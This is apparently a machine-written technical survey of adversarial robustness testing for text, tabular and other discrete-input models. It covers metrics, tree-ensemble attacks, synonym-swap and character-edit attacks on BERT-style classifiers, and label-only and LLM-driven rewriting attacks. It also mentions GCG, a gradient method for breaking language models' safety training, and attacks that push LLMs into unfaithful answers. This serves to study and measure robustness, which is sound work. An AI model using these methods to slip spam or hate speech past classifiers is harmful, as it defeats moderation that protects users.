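# Testing the Robustness of Text, Tabular and Other Discrete-Input Models with Adversarial Attacks

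## How an attack measures robustness when inputs are discrete

An adversarial attack tests a machine-learning model by starting from an input the model handles correctly and searching for a small change that makes the model err without changing the correct answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and a model is robust to the extent that no such examples exist. The best-known attacks work on images, where the change can be a slight shift in the brightness of many pixels.

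Many models take discrete inputs, such as the words of a film review, the columns of a loan application, the statements of a program or the links of a graph. These consist of separate units with nothing in between. For example, no word lies halfway between "good" and "fine", and no applicant can have 2.4 children. This affects both how an attack can search for adversarial inputs and how far anyone can trust the resulting measure of robustness.

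### From a test set to a robust accuracy

Suppose a spam filter classifies 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly. The tester sets the 100 errors aside and runs the attack on the other 900. For each message, the attack sends changed versions to the filter, one per query (a single call to the model), until the filter misclassifies one or the query budget runs out. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a changed version that the model misclassifies. If the attack succeeds on 360 messages, the rate is 360 out of 900, or 40%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and during the attack, here 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. It equals the original accuracy times one minus the attack success rate: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

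Papers use different names for these figures and, more awkwardly, different denominators. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, call the second figure "after-attack accuracy". Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, define the success rate as the share of all generated examples that the model misclassifies. If the tester attacks all 1,000 messages, the 100 that the filter already misclassified will normally count as successes too, and the rate rises from 40% to 46% with no change in the filter or the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when the attack starts solely from correctly classified inputs. In the spam example, subtracting the 40% success rate from one gives 60%, which is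 the robust accuracy on the 900 messages the filter originally classified correctly, not on all 1,000.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has this mismatch. It compares an attack-based figure, computed over correctly classified inputs, with a certified figure (backed by proof), computed over all inputs. The attack-based figure is higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper notes the different denominators and attributes the gap to a cautious statistical bound, but some gap would remain even with a perfect bound, because ordinary misclassifications lower only the certified figure.

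The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has two published parts, an overview (ISO, 2021) and a guide to formal methods (ISO, 2023). In June 2026, ISO still listed the third part, on statistical methods, as a draft. That draft (ISO, 2025) covers text and tabular data, but the two standard attacks it names for measuring adversarial robustness, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, both use gradients.

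### Why gradients do not lead to words or table rows

A gradient measures how fast the model's error grows as each input number changes. The fast gradient sign method computes it once and moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. Both work on images because a pixel's value can change slightly and still be valid.

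A language model looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. The gradient gives a direction in which to move those numbers, but the resulting point is almost never the embedding of any word. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) measured this gap in the related task of finding the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. After optimisation without constraints, the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors and the closest real word was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

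Gradient steps also work poorly on one-hot vectors, the usual encoding for categories. A one-hot vector has a slot for every possible value, with a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 elsewhere. If the slots stand for employed, unemployed and retired, a gradient step might turn an employed applicant's vector from (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.3, −0.1), which doesn't represent any of the three. Rounding gives "employed" again, so the step has no effect. A step big enough to change the rounded result may well leave the small region in which the gradient accurately predicts how the model's output changes.

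Attackers can postpone the problem of discrete inputs by feeding the model weighted blends of words. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a classifier of financial news and a vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces. With 99.994% of the weight on the original piece, the blend was practically a real sentence, but a small step then hardly changed the weights. For the experiment in which they followed the gradient over some distance, they cut the original piece's weight to about 42%, which produced a blend that no person could write. Gradients can still guide a search for adversarial text, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) builds an attack on them. The attack also needs a way to turn the result into actual words and then check them, since a single inserted "not" can reverse a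 sentence's meaning.

Decision trees cause a different difficulty. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a row (such as whether the web address is longer than 54 characters) and gives the same score to every row that ends at the same leaf. Ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost combine the scores of many trees, but the output is still flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps.

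Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how badly this can distort a measurement. They trained XGBoost to recognise phishing pages, with 98.1% accuracy, and attacked it with ZOO, which estimates gradients by nudging one feature at a time and measuring the change in the model's score. Accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, was 0.980. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, lowered the same average to 0.362. ZOO had the larger budget, 980 queries per page at each perturbation size by their formula, against 150 for Square Attack. Raising ZOO's refinement steps from 20 to 200 did not help, because a nudge that crosses none of the model's split thresholds gives a gradient estimate of zero however often it is repeated. The choice of attack also changed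 which model looked safer. A random forest scored 0.915 under ZOO, below XGBoost's 0.980, but 0.793 under Square Attack, far above XGBoost's 0.362. These are single runs on 300 test pages, but the gaps are large enough to leave little doubt about their direction.

Attacks can work around the stepwise output of tree-based models. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) follows the gradient of a smooth approximation of the trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over the leaves instead of using gradients, changing the leaf that the input reaches in one tree at a time.

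### Goal, candidate set, filter and search method

An attack that cannot simply follow a gradient has to generate changed inputs and choose among them. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for attacks on language models, divides this work into four parts:

- The goal is the condition for success, usually any wrong label and sometimes one particular wrong label.
- The candidate set contains the replacements that the attack considers for one word, character or feature, for example five near-synonyms. (TextAttack's own term for the part that produces them is "transformation".)
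- The filter is an automatic check that rejects changed inputs judged invalid, perhaps because a grammar checker finds an error or a similarity score is too low. TextAttack calls these checks "constraints".
- The search method decides which candidates to try, and in what order, in light of the model's answers so far.

The candidate sets and the filter together define the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that the test allows. The search method determines how much of that set the attack checks. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) also separates the two, so that it can compare search algorithms on identical sets of permitted texts.

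An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the effect of its search method is separated from the effect of its rules for replacement words. Two well-known word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and the Genetic Attack, differ both in how they search and in how similar a replacement word must be. TextFooler's published success rate was higher because its rules were looser. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both attacks, the Genetic Attack's search did better.

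Search matters because perturbation sets quickly become very large. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five alternatives, each position has six options including the original word, which gives 6²⁰ possible texts, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 100,000 years. If at most two words can be swapped, there are only 4,851 texts: the original, 20 × 5 = 100 with one swap, and 190 × 25 = 4,750 with two, since there are 190 pairs of positions and 5 × 5 = 25 combinations for each pair. Trying all of these at the same rate takes about five seconds. This exhaustive check has no search error, but it covers only texts with at most two swaps.

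For larger sets, attacks test only some of the texts. A greedy search might use 20 queries to find which words most affect the model's output, then go through the words in that order, trying five alternatives for each and keeping the best. It needs at most 120 queries, compared with 3.7 quadrillion to test every text. But it can miss a pair of swaps that fool the model only in combination, because neither swap looks promising by itself.

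Some tests involve no search at all. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a fixed list of edits to a few spam messages: "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", some extra spaces, and a polite closing phrase. None of the edited messages passed as legitimate. They also used projected gradient descent to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41% at the largest setting, and concluded that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. That conclusion goes too far, because only the image model faced an optimised attack, which may explain the whole difference in results.

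### Two opposite errors

A failed attack can mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack did not find one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that one valid paraphrase that flips the prediction proves the model vulnerable, whereas a failed search through a finite list (theirs had at most 40 paraphrases per sentence) is weak evidence of robustness. They advise researchers to report failures together with the search procedure. But the proof of vulnerability holds only if the paraphrase is valid, and they used a sentence-embedding model, not a reader, to judge whether a paraphrase was close enough.

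Automatic checks of this sort can accept edits that change a text's meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a film review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the attack was counted as a success. The classifier is hard to fault, because the new text has a different meaning and a reader might also call it negative. The example therefore fails on meaning preservation and arguably on label preservation. These conditions are separate, since replacing "why" with "wherefore", as Morris and colleagues point out, can keep a passage's meaning but change the correct label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. In tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues observe, changing one entry from "employed" to "unemployed" is the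 smallest possible edit by count, but a lender that then refuses the loan has made no mistake.

So a weak search makes a model look too robust, and an invalid example counted as a success makes it look too fragile. To see how the two combine, fix a definition of a valid change (people dispute these definitions, but any measurement needs one) and return to the 900 messages that the spam filter got right. Suppose someone knew, for each message, whether a valid adversarial example exists:

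| | Attack reports success | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| A valid adversarial example exists | 300 | 150 |
| No valid adversarial example exists | 60 | 390 |

The reported robust accuracy counts everything in the right-hand column: 150 + 390 = 540 of 1,000 messages, or 54%. The true robust accuracy counts everything in the bottom row: 60 + 390 = 450, or 45%. The 390 messages appear in both sums and cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves, as shares of all test inputs:

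**reported − true robust accuracy = share vulnerable but missed − share flagged only through invalid examples**

Here the reported 54% is 15% − 6% = 9 percentage points too high. If the test had missed 60 messages instead of 150, the two errors would cancel and 54% would be correct, even though the test had misjudged 120 messages. The test can miss messages because of a poor search, but also because the candidate set leaves out a good synonym or a filter rejects a harmless edit.

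*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) repeats a familiar rule from work on images, that an attack gives an upper bound on worst-case performance. A better attack can only lower the figure. The rule assumes that every success is valid, in which case the last term of the formula is zero and the reported figure cannot fall below the true one. Image tests usually meet this condition by definition, because they permit every image within a set distance of the original. In a text or table test, the reported figure is an upper bound on worst-case performance over all the changes the filter accepts, including invalid ones. It is sure to be an upper bound for the truly valid changes only if the filter never accepts an invalid one. Otherwise, the reported figure can be above or below the true one.

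Human checking can restore the upper bound, but makes it looser. Suppose judges reject the examples found for 100 of the 360 broken messages. Counting those 100 as survivors raises robust accuracy to 64%, which is a valid upper bound again. In the table, only 60 messages were flagged without good reason, so the other 40 rejected messages have a valid adversarial example that the attack never reached because it stopped at the invalid one. Getting a tighter bound requires resuming the search on the rejected messages.

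The phishing experiment contains both errors. ZOO's 0.980 greatly overstates XGBoost's robustness to small numerical changes. Square Attack's 0.362 corrects that, but none of the attacks that Rajhans and Khawarev ran checked whether a changed row could exist. They argue that unrestricted changes are reasonable for phishing, because the attacker builds the page and controls most of its features, and less so for network traffic, where packet counts limit byte counts. But even an attacker who controls a yes-or-no feature can only choose between its two values. Those values always lie at least two standard deviations apart, so a shift of at most 0.3 can never carry a page from one to the other, and any change to such a feature produces a row that no web page has. The true figure for real phishing pages could therefore be well above 0.362. It could also be lower, if a longer search would have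 found valid changes that 150 random trials missed.

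## Word substitution and paraphrase attacks

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built a family of attacks that swap single words in a text to test classifiers trained for one task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The strongest of these classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. Researchers now use these attacks mostly as baselines, but newer attacks on large language models still reuse parts of them.

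### A greedy attack on one film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses the tested model's confidence in each label but nothing inside the model. One of the reviews attacked in the paper reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, correctly classified it as negative. The paper gives the original and final texts but not the intermediate steps, so the confidences and candidate counts below are illustrative.

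The attack first queries the model with the original text and gets a confidence of 0.95 in "negative". Then it removes each of the 12 words in turn and queries the model with what is left. The importance of a word is the resulting drop in confidence:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

Here X is the text, Y the correct label and F_Y the model's confidence in that label. If removing the word changes the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the score. With only two labels, the confidences sum to one, so this addition doubles the score.

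Suppose removing "contrived" lowers the confidence to 0.70, which gives the word an importance of 0.25. "Totally" scores 0.15, "situations" scores 0.10, and the other words score less. TextFooler skips stop words such as "the" and "in" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Next, the attack looks up the 50 words closest to "contrived" in a table of word embeddings and drops those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 or a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a separate sentence encoder to check that the meaning has not changed too much. Suppose six candidates survive. The attack queries the target model with all six versions, and none changes the prediction, so it keeps "engineered", which lowers the confidence most, to 0.74. Five candidates survive for "totally", and "fully" lowers the confidence to 0.58. Four survive for "situations",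 and "circumstances" lowers it to 0.41, so the model now classifies the review as positive. If several candidates had changed the prediction, TextFooler would have chosen the one whose sentence was most similar to the original.

The final text matches the one Jin and colleagues report, with the characters in "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality". The illustrative run took 1 + 12 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 28 queries. The attack needs one query for the original text, one for each word in it, and one for each surviving candidate of every word it visits. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 126 queries for this LSTM on film reviews of about 20 words.

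Ranking the words uses much of a small query budget, but it makes the attack more effective. On the same kind of review, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

This ranking measures how much the model relies on each word by removing it, but it doesn't measure how much any available synonym would change the result, and an important word may have no usable synonym. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), another greedy attack from 2019, avoids this problem by testing synonyms for all the words before ranking them. Its ranking combines each word's importance with the drop in confidence caused by its best synonym. This requires more queries up front.

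### Where the candidates come from

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. It pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses, so some candidates may not fit the context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits here, but WordNet also offers "urge", from the sense in which a travel agent recommends staying at home.

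TextFooler instead uses embeddings, in which every word has neighbours, so the number of candidates depends on the similarity threshold. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, in which synonyms have been moved closer together and antonyms further apart.

Neither source accounts for the sentence around the word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by using BERT to generate replacements. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from their context, and a single pass over the sentence yields a list of likely words for every position. The attack leaves the word visible at this stage, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. (Chiang and Lee say BERT-Attack hides the word when generating candidates, but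 the original paper hides it only when ranking words by importance.) BERT also doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

A fourth source is HowNet, a hand-made database that describes each sense of a word using a set of about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, allow a swap if the two words share a part of speech and have a sense with identical sememes. In short film reviews, this gave them 11.0 candidates per word, against 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from embeddings combined with a language-model check. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet gave no substitutes, while HowNet gave more than 60, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". These swaps preserve the sentiment label but change the meaning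 of the sentence, although Zang and colleagues count the example as a success for sememes. The automatic sources have a similar problem, since Chiang and Lee found that true synonyms make up only a small fraction of the candidates from embeddings and from BERT.

### Genetic and particle-swarm search

A greedy attack never revises an earlier swap, so it can miss word substitutions that work only in combination. Two attacks from the same period maintain many altered texts at once.

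*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic attack that starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one substitution. To make a substitution, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the embedding table. It takes up to eight of these neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most plausible in context, and inserts the one that most raises the target model's confidence in the wrong label. If none of the 60 versions fools the target model, the attack keeps the best one and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents at random, favouring versions closer to success. The child takes each word from one parent or the other and then receives one more substitution. The attack repeats this for up to 20 generations.

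In one example, the original review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying". It also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The new wording was, if anything, harsher, but an LSTM that had classified the original as negative with 78.0% confidence classified the altered review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

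The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews from IMDB, a film website, when it could change at most 20% of the words. A greedy version that used the same substitution step succeeded on 52%. Both versions chose from the same candidate words, so the difference comes from the search. However, the greedy version did not use TextFooler's importance ranking to pick which words to change, so it was a weak baseline.

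Zang and colleagues paired their sememe candidates with particle swarm optimisation, and the combination is known as SememePSO. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text. For every word position d, a particle has a velocity v, which determines how likely the word is to change. The update rule is:

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d the word in the best text that this particle has found, and g_d the word in the best text that any particle has found. The particle copies the word from one of these best texts with a probability that rises with v_d. The function I compares two words and, as printed, returns 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. This would make a particle less likely to copy a word it lacks, so the signs are presumably reversed. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The probability of moving towards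 the particle's own best text also falls, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best text rises, so the particles explore separately at first and converge later.

Zang and colleagues combined each source of candidate words with each search method to separate their effects. Against BERT on short film reviews, with WordNet candidates, greedy search succeeded on 64.6% of texts, genetic search on 78.4% and particle swarm on 80.9%. With greedy search, the rate was 56.2% for embedding candidates, 64.6% for WordNet and 74.8% for sememes. Sememes with particle swarm reached 91.2%. Both the candidates and the search method matter, but the comparison does not hold the number of queries equal, and the gain from sememes comes from a much larger perturbation set.

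The cost of these attacks is harder to pin down. Li and colleagues measured queries per text against a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, and so did Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*:

| Attack | Candidates | Search | Queries, Li and colleagues | Queries, Enhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | embeddings | greedy | 1,134 | 107 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | greedy | 454 | 787 |
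| PWWS | WordNet | greedy | – | 1,439 |
| Genetic attack | embeddings, language model | genetic | 6,493 | – |
| SememePSO | sememes | particle swarm | – | 104,624 |

The two studies' query counts for TextFooler differ by a factor of ten, and they give opposite results on whether TextFooler or BERT-Attack needs fewer queries. The lower TextFooler figure cannot be a full count for reviews of normal length, because TextFooler uses one query per word just to rank the words, and IMDB reviews averaged 215 words in Li and colleagues' test.

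Enhos and colleagues also present their own attack, which averages 27.5 queries with a success rate of 99.7%. It saves queries by using a dictionary of substitutions that have changed predictions before. To build the dictionary, they took 200 frequent words, chose 100 reviews containing each, and attacked every review many times. The 27.5 average excludes these preparatory queries. When they built the dictionary by attacking a similar model instead of the target, the attack averaged 30.0 queries and succeeded on 99.3% of texts.

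### Using gradients to choose words

All of these attacks must query the model to learn what a swap does. An attacker with full access to the model can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, start from one-hot vectors, here with a slot for every word in the vocabulary. Replacing word a with word b at position i changes slot a from 1 to 0 and slot b from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the model's loss J (its error) for each slot, so the estimated change in loss is:

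ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

If the slope is 0.5 for "terrific" and −0.2 for "good", the estimated effect of replacing "good" with "terrific" is an increase of 0.7. A 20-word review and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow about 600,000 single swaps. Measuring each swap's effect exactly would take as many queries, but HotFlip estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

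HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth trying. Because a swap can change the input too much for this estimate to be accurate, HotFlip checks the model's actual output to determine whether the attack succeeded. To make several swaps, it keeps a few promising texts and recalculates the gradient for each after every change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for characters and only briefly tested it on words. They required a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, excluded stop words, and allowed one or two swaps. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified film reviews in their test. This is weak evidence about how well gradients guide word swaps, since the rules left very few texts to choose from. *OutFlip* (2021) builds similar rules into the calculation, so it looks for the largest estimated increase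 only among permitted words.

Another approach is to optimise probabilities in place of words. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* keeps a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each word in the vocabulary. A standard function, softmax, turns each row into a set of probabilities. A text drawn from these probabilities contains only real words, which avoids the rounding problem that ordinary gradient steps run into. But drawing a word at random is itself a jump, and a gradient cannot pass through it. During the optimisation, the attack therefore replaces each draw with a smooth blend, called a Gumbel-softmax sample:

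π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θᵢₖ + gᵢₖ)/T)

The g terms are random noise, and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight in each blend goes to one word, and each word wins as often as its probability says it should. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the full quantity that the attack minimises:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃)

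The first term is low when the model errs. The second penalises text that a language model finds improbable, and the third penalises text whose meaning differs from that of the original x. After the optimisation, the attack draws actual texts from Θ and tests them. Unlike a filter, the penalties can let through a text that breaks the intended limits, because a large enough drop in the first term can outweigh them.

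An earlier method, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018), used the same noise technique to train a network that proposes substitutions for any text. It needs the target's gradients during training, but it doesn't run a new optimisation for each text.

### Attacks that see only the label

Many commercial services return a label without a confidence score. TextFooler's importance formula is then useless, because removing a single word usually doesn't change the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) works backwards from a text that the model already misclassifies. To find one, the attack picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces those words one at a time with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and runs a genetic search from this much smaller set of changes.

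Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, keep the random start and replace the genetic search with a form of sampling. At each step, their attack picks one of the changed positions and proposes another synonym for it. Before spending a query, it calculates an acceptance score:

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)])

Here x* is the current text and x′ is the proposed one. The function π estimates how good a text would be as an adversarial example, and g adjusts for how similar the two texts are to the original. LBA accepts the proposal if α exceeds a random number, so it sometimes accepts weaker proposals, which keeps the search from getting stuck. LBA queries the model only for proposals it accepts.

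The estimate π is the product of two quantities. The first is a quality score based half on reducing the number of changed words, a quarter on similarity in meaning, and a quarter on grammar and fluency. The second grows exponentially with the number of successful examples so far that include a change at that position, so a position with three more successes than another gets e³ ≈ 20 times the weight. The search can therefore settle quickly on a few positions.

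LBA samples only positions that its random start changed, so this part of the search cannot reach the best adversarial example if that example changes any other word. Guo and colleagues nevertheless present sampling as a way to consider all combinations of positions, which greedy methods cannot do.

Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, including the queries for the random start. These were 50, 100 and 150 for short film reviews, and 400, 700 and 1,000 for the longer IMDB reviews. With 50 queries against BERT, LBA and all four rival label-only attacks succeeded on 90.7% of short reviews. Their success rates were identical because they were given the same random start, which determines whether an attack succeeds. However, LBA altered only 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the best rival. On IMDB reviews with 400 queries, the figures were 4.2% and 14.1%.

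TextFooler, which had access to confidence scores, succeeded on only 13.7% of the short reviews within 50 queries, but on 73.2% within 150. It uses about 20 queries to rank the words by importance, then changes them one at a time. An attack with a random start changes many words at once and later undoes the changes it doesn't need.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without task-specific training if the user describes the task and lists the labels in a prompt. This creates a new difficulty for attacks because the model may give a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when asked to choose among six emotions including "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, address this case and classifiers that return a varying number of labels per text.

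Wang and colleagues' attack first uses the target model to label 50 texts. It groups the texts and their labels into clusters of similar meaning, so "joy", "happy" and "love" might share a cluster, and trains a substitute model to predict the cluster. It then attacks the substitute, aiming for the cluster furthest in meaning from the text, and tries the result on the target with a single query. When the target is a language model, they count any change of label as a success. Taken literally, that includes a change from "joy" to "happy", which is barely an error. For classifiers that assign several labels, the attack aims to minimize the overlap between the old and new sets of labels.

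Other attacks use a language model to rewrite the whole text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), an attacking model rewrites a message for up to eight rounds. After each round, it receives feedback on whether the target still classified the message correctly and whether a language model judged the new version similar enough to the original. The attacking model can make any change that passes this similarity check, rather than choosing from a list of permitted words. A more elaborate version adds models that analyse the target's decision and plan the next rewrite.

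Published results for language models as classifiers cover quite different perturbation sets:

| Study | Models attacked | Permitted changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, a GPT-4o-mini variant | synonym swaps; 50 queries | short film reviews: 90%, 97%, 72% |
| Guo and colleagues | the same three | synonym swaps; 200 queries | Yelp reviews: 63%, 75%, 51% |
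| Wang and colleagues | several, including GPT models | word changes found on a substitute; one query | over 40% on several models |
| Sultana and colleagues, elaborate version | GPT-4o | rewrites that a language model judges similar | 47% to 97% across five datasets |
| Sultana and colleagues, elaborate version | Llama 3 70B | rewrites that a language model judges similar | 61% to 100% across five datasets |

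Simple word swaps still work on general-purpose language models, at least on the small ones that Guo and colleagues tested. But some of these swaps succeed because they change what the text says. When they had GPT-4o relabel the short film reviews that LBA had altered to attack BERT, it gave only 66% of them their original label.

Sultana and colleagues also ran PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model makes typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases from fixed instructions. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts, which seems at first to contradict the result for word swaps. They attribute the low rate to the strength of modern models. But PromptAttack, unlike their own attacks, does not analyse why an attempt failed and adjust, and LBA's results suggest that searching with feedback makes small edits much more effective. This comparison is tentative because the models and datasets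 differ.

Their high rates should also be read with some care. They attacked only harmful texts, such as spam, hate speech and false political statements, to get them classified as harmless, so the rates don't cover harmless texts classified as harmful. The similarity check let some poor rewrites through. In the simpler version of the attack on Llama 3 70B, many successful spam messages were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet the judge gave them high scores. These messages may have lost too much of their content to still count as spam.

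### When the model writes an answer

A model that answers questions in its own words has no fixed label to change, so an attack on it needs another definition of success. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) gives one for systems that provide the model with a question and documents containing the answer. The attack may reword the question but not change the documents. It succeeds if the original answer was faithful to the documents, the new answer is not, and the two questions are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges both faithfulness and equivalence. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of originally faithful answers.

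Sharma and colleagues also report an "adversarial accuracy", which differs from robust accuracy. It requires both a faithful answer and a reworded question that means the same as the original, so a rewording that changes the meaning counts against the model even when the model answers it faithfully.

One set of experiments compares word swaps with full rewording on the same models. One of the word-swapping attacks adapts GCG, a method for breaking language models' safety training which, much like HotFlip, uses gradients on one-hot inputs. BERT generates the candidate words, and a sentence-similarity check filters them. Another attack, SECA, uses a language model to generate whole new phrasings, keeps only those that pass an equivalence check, and builds on the best. Both attacks try to make the target model reply "Unable to answer". Against Llama 3.1 8B, the adapted GCG succeeded on 24% of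 the questions in FaithEval and 2% in ANAH-v2, two sets of test questions. SECA succeeded on 61% and 20%. Since the goal was the same, SECA's lead must come from its candidates, its search or its stricter check. The check matters because GCG's similarity filter can let through questions that fail the final equivalence test and so count as failed attacks.

For models available only through a paid interface, SECA uses a judge's score of the answer and needs no access to probabilities. Its success rates on FaithEval were 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 52% for GPT-5-nano, 57% for both GPT-5-chat and MiniMax-M2.1, and 70% for GPT-5-mini. On ANAH-v2 they ranged from 10% for GPT-5-chat to 40% for MiniMax-M2.1.

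FaithEval's figures are high partly because its documents contain deliberately false statements that a faithful answer has to repeat. If a new phrasing leads the model to answer from its general knowledge, the answer may be true and still count as a failure. ANAH-v2 does not test models this way, so its lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use. Declining to answer also counts as unfaithful, and refusals or hedges appeared in 23% of SECA's successes against the models behind paid interfaces. Sharma and colleagues tested mainly small models without extended reasoning, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

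## Character edits

The attacks in the previous section are meant to replace words with synonyms, but many of the replacements have a different meaning. An attacker can instead misspell the original words. A reader still recognises "terrible" with a letter missing, but a model may have rarely seen that misspelling.

### Counting the possible edits

Testers usually measure a misspelling by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Hello" is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and two from "Haloo". Swapping two neighbouring letters, a common typing error, counts as two edits.

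Take a text of 50 characters in an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The strings within one edit of it are:

- 1,300 replacements, because each of the 50 characters can become any of 26 others.
- 1,327 insertions. There are 51 gaps and 27 symbols, which gives 1,377 combinations, but 50 of them are duplicates, because inserting a letter just before an identical letter has the same result as inserting it just after.
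- At most 50 deletions. Double letters reduce the number, since deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo".
- The original text.

At most 2,678 strings are within one edit of the input, and about 3.5 million are within two. At a thousand queries a second, a tester could try every single edit in under three seconds but would need about an hour to try every pair. For larger numbers of edits, the tester can either search part of the set or use a proof that covers all of it.

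*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as k-robust at a text if no string within k character edits of that text changes the model's prediction. This definition is exact and easy to check for k = 1, but it treats every string within k edits as a valid change.

### Why one letter can matter

Most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a typo may split it into several. For example, "terrible" might be one token and "terrble" three, none of them related to the original.

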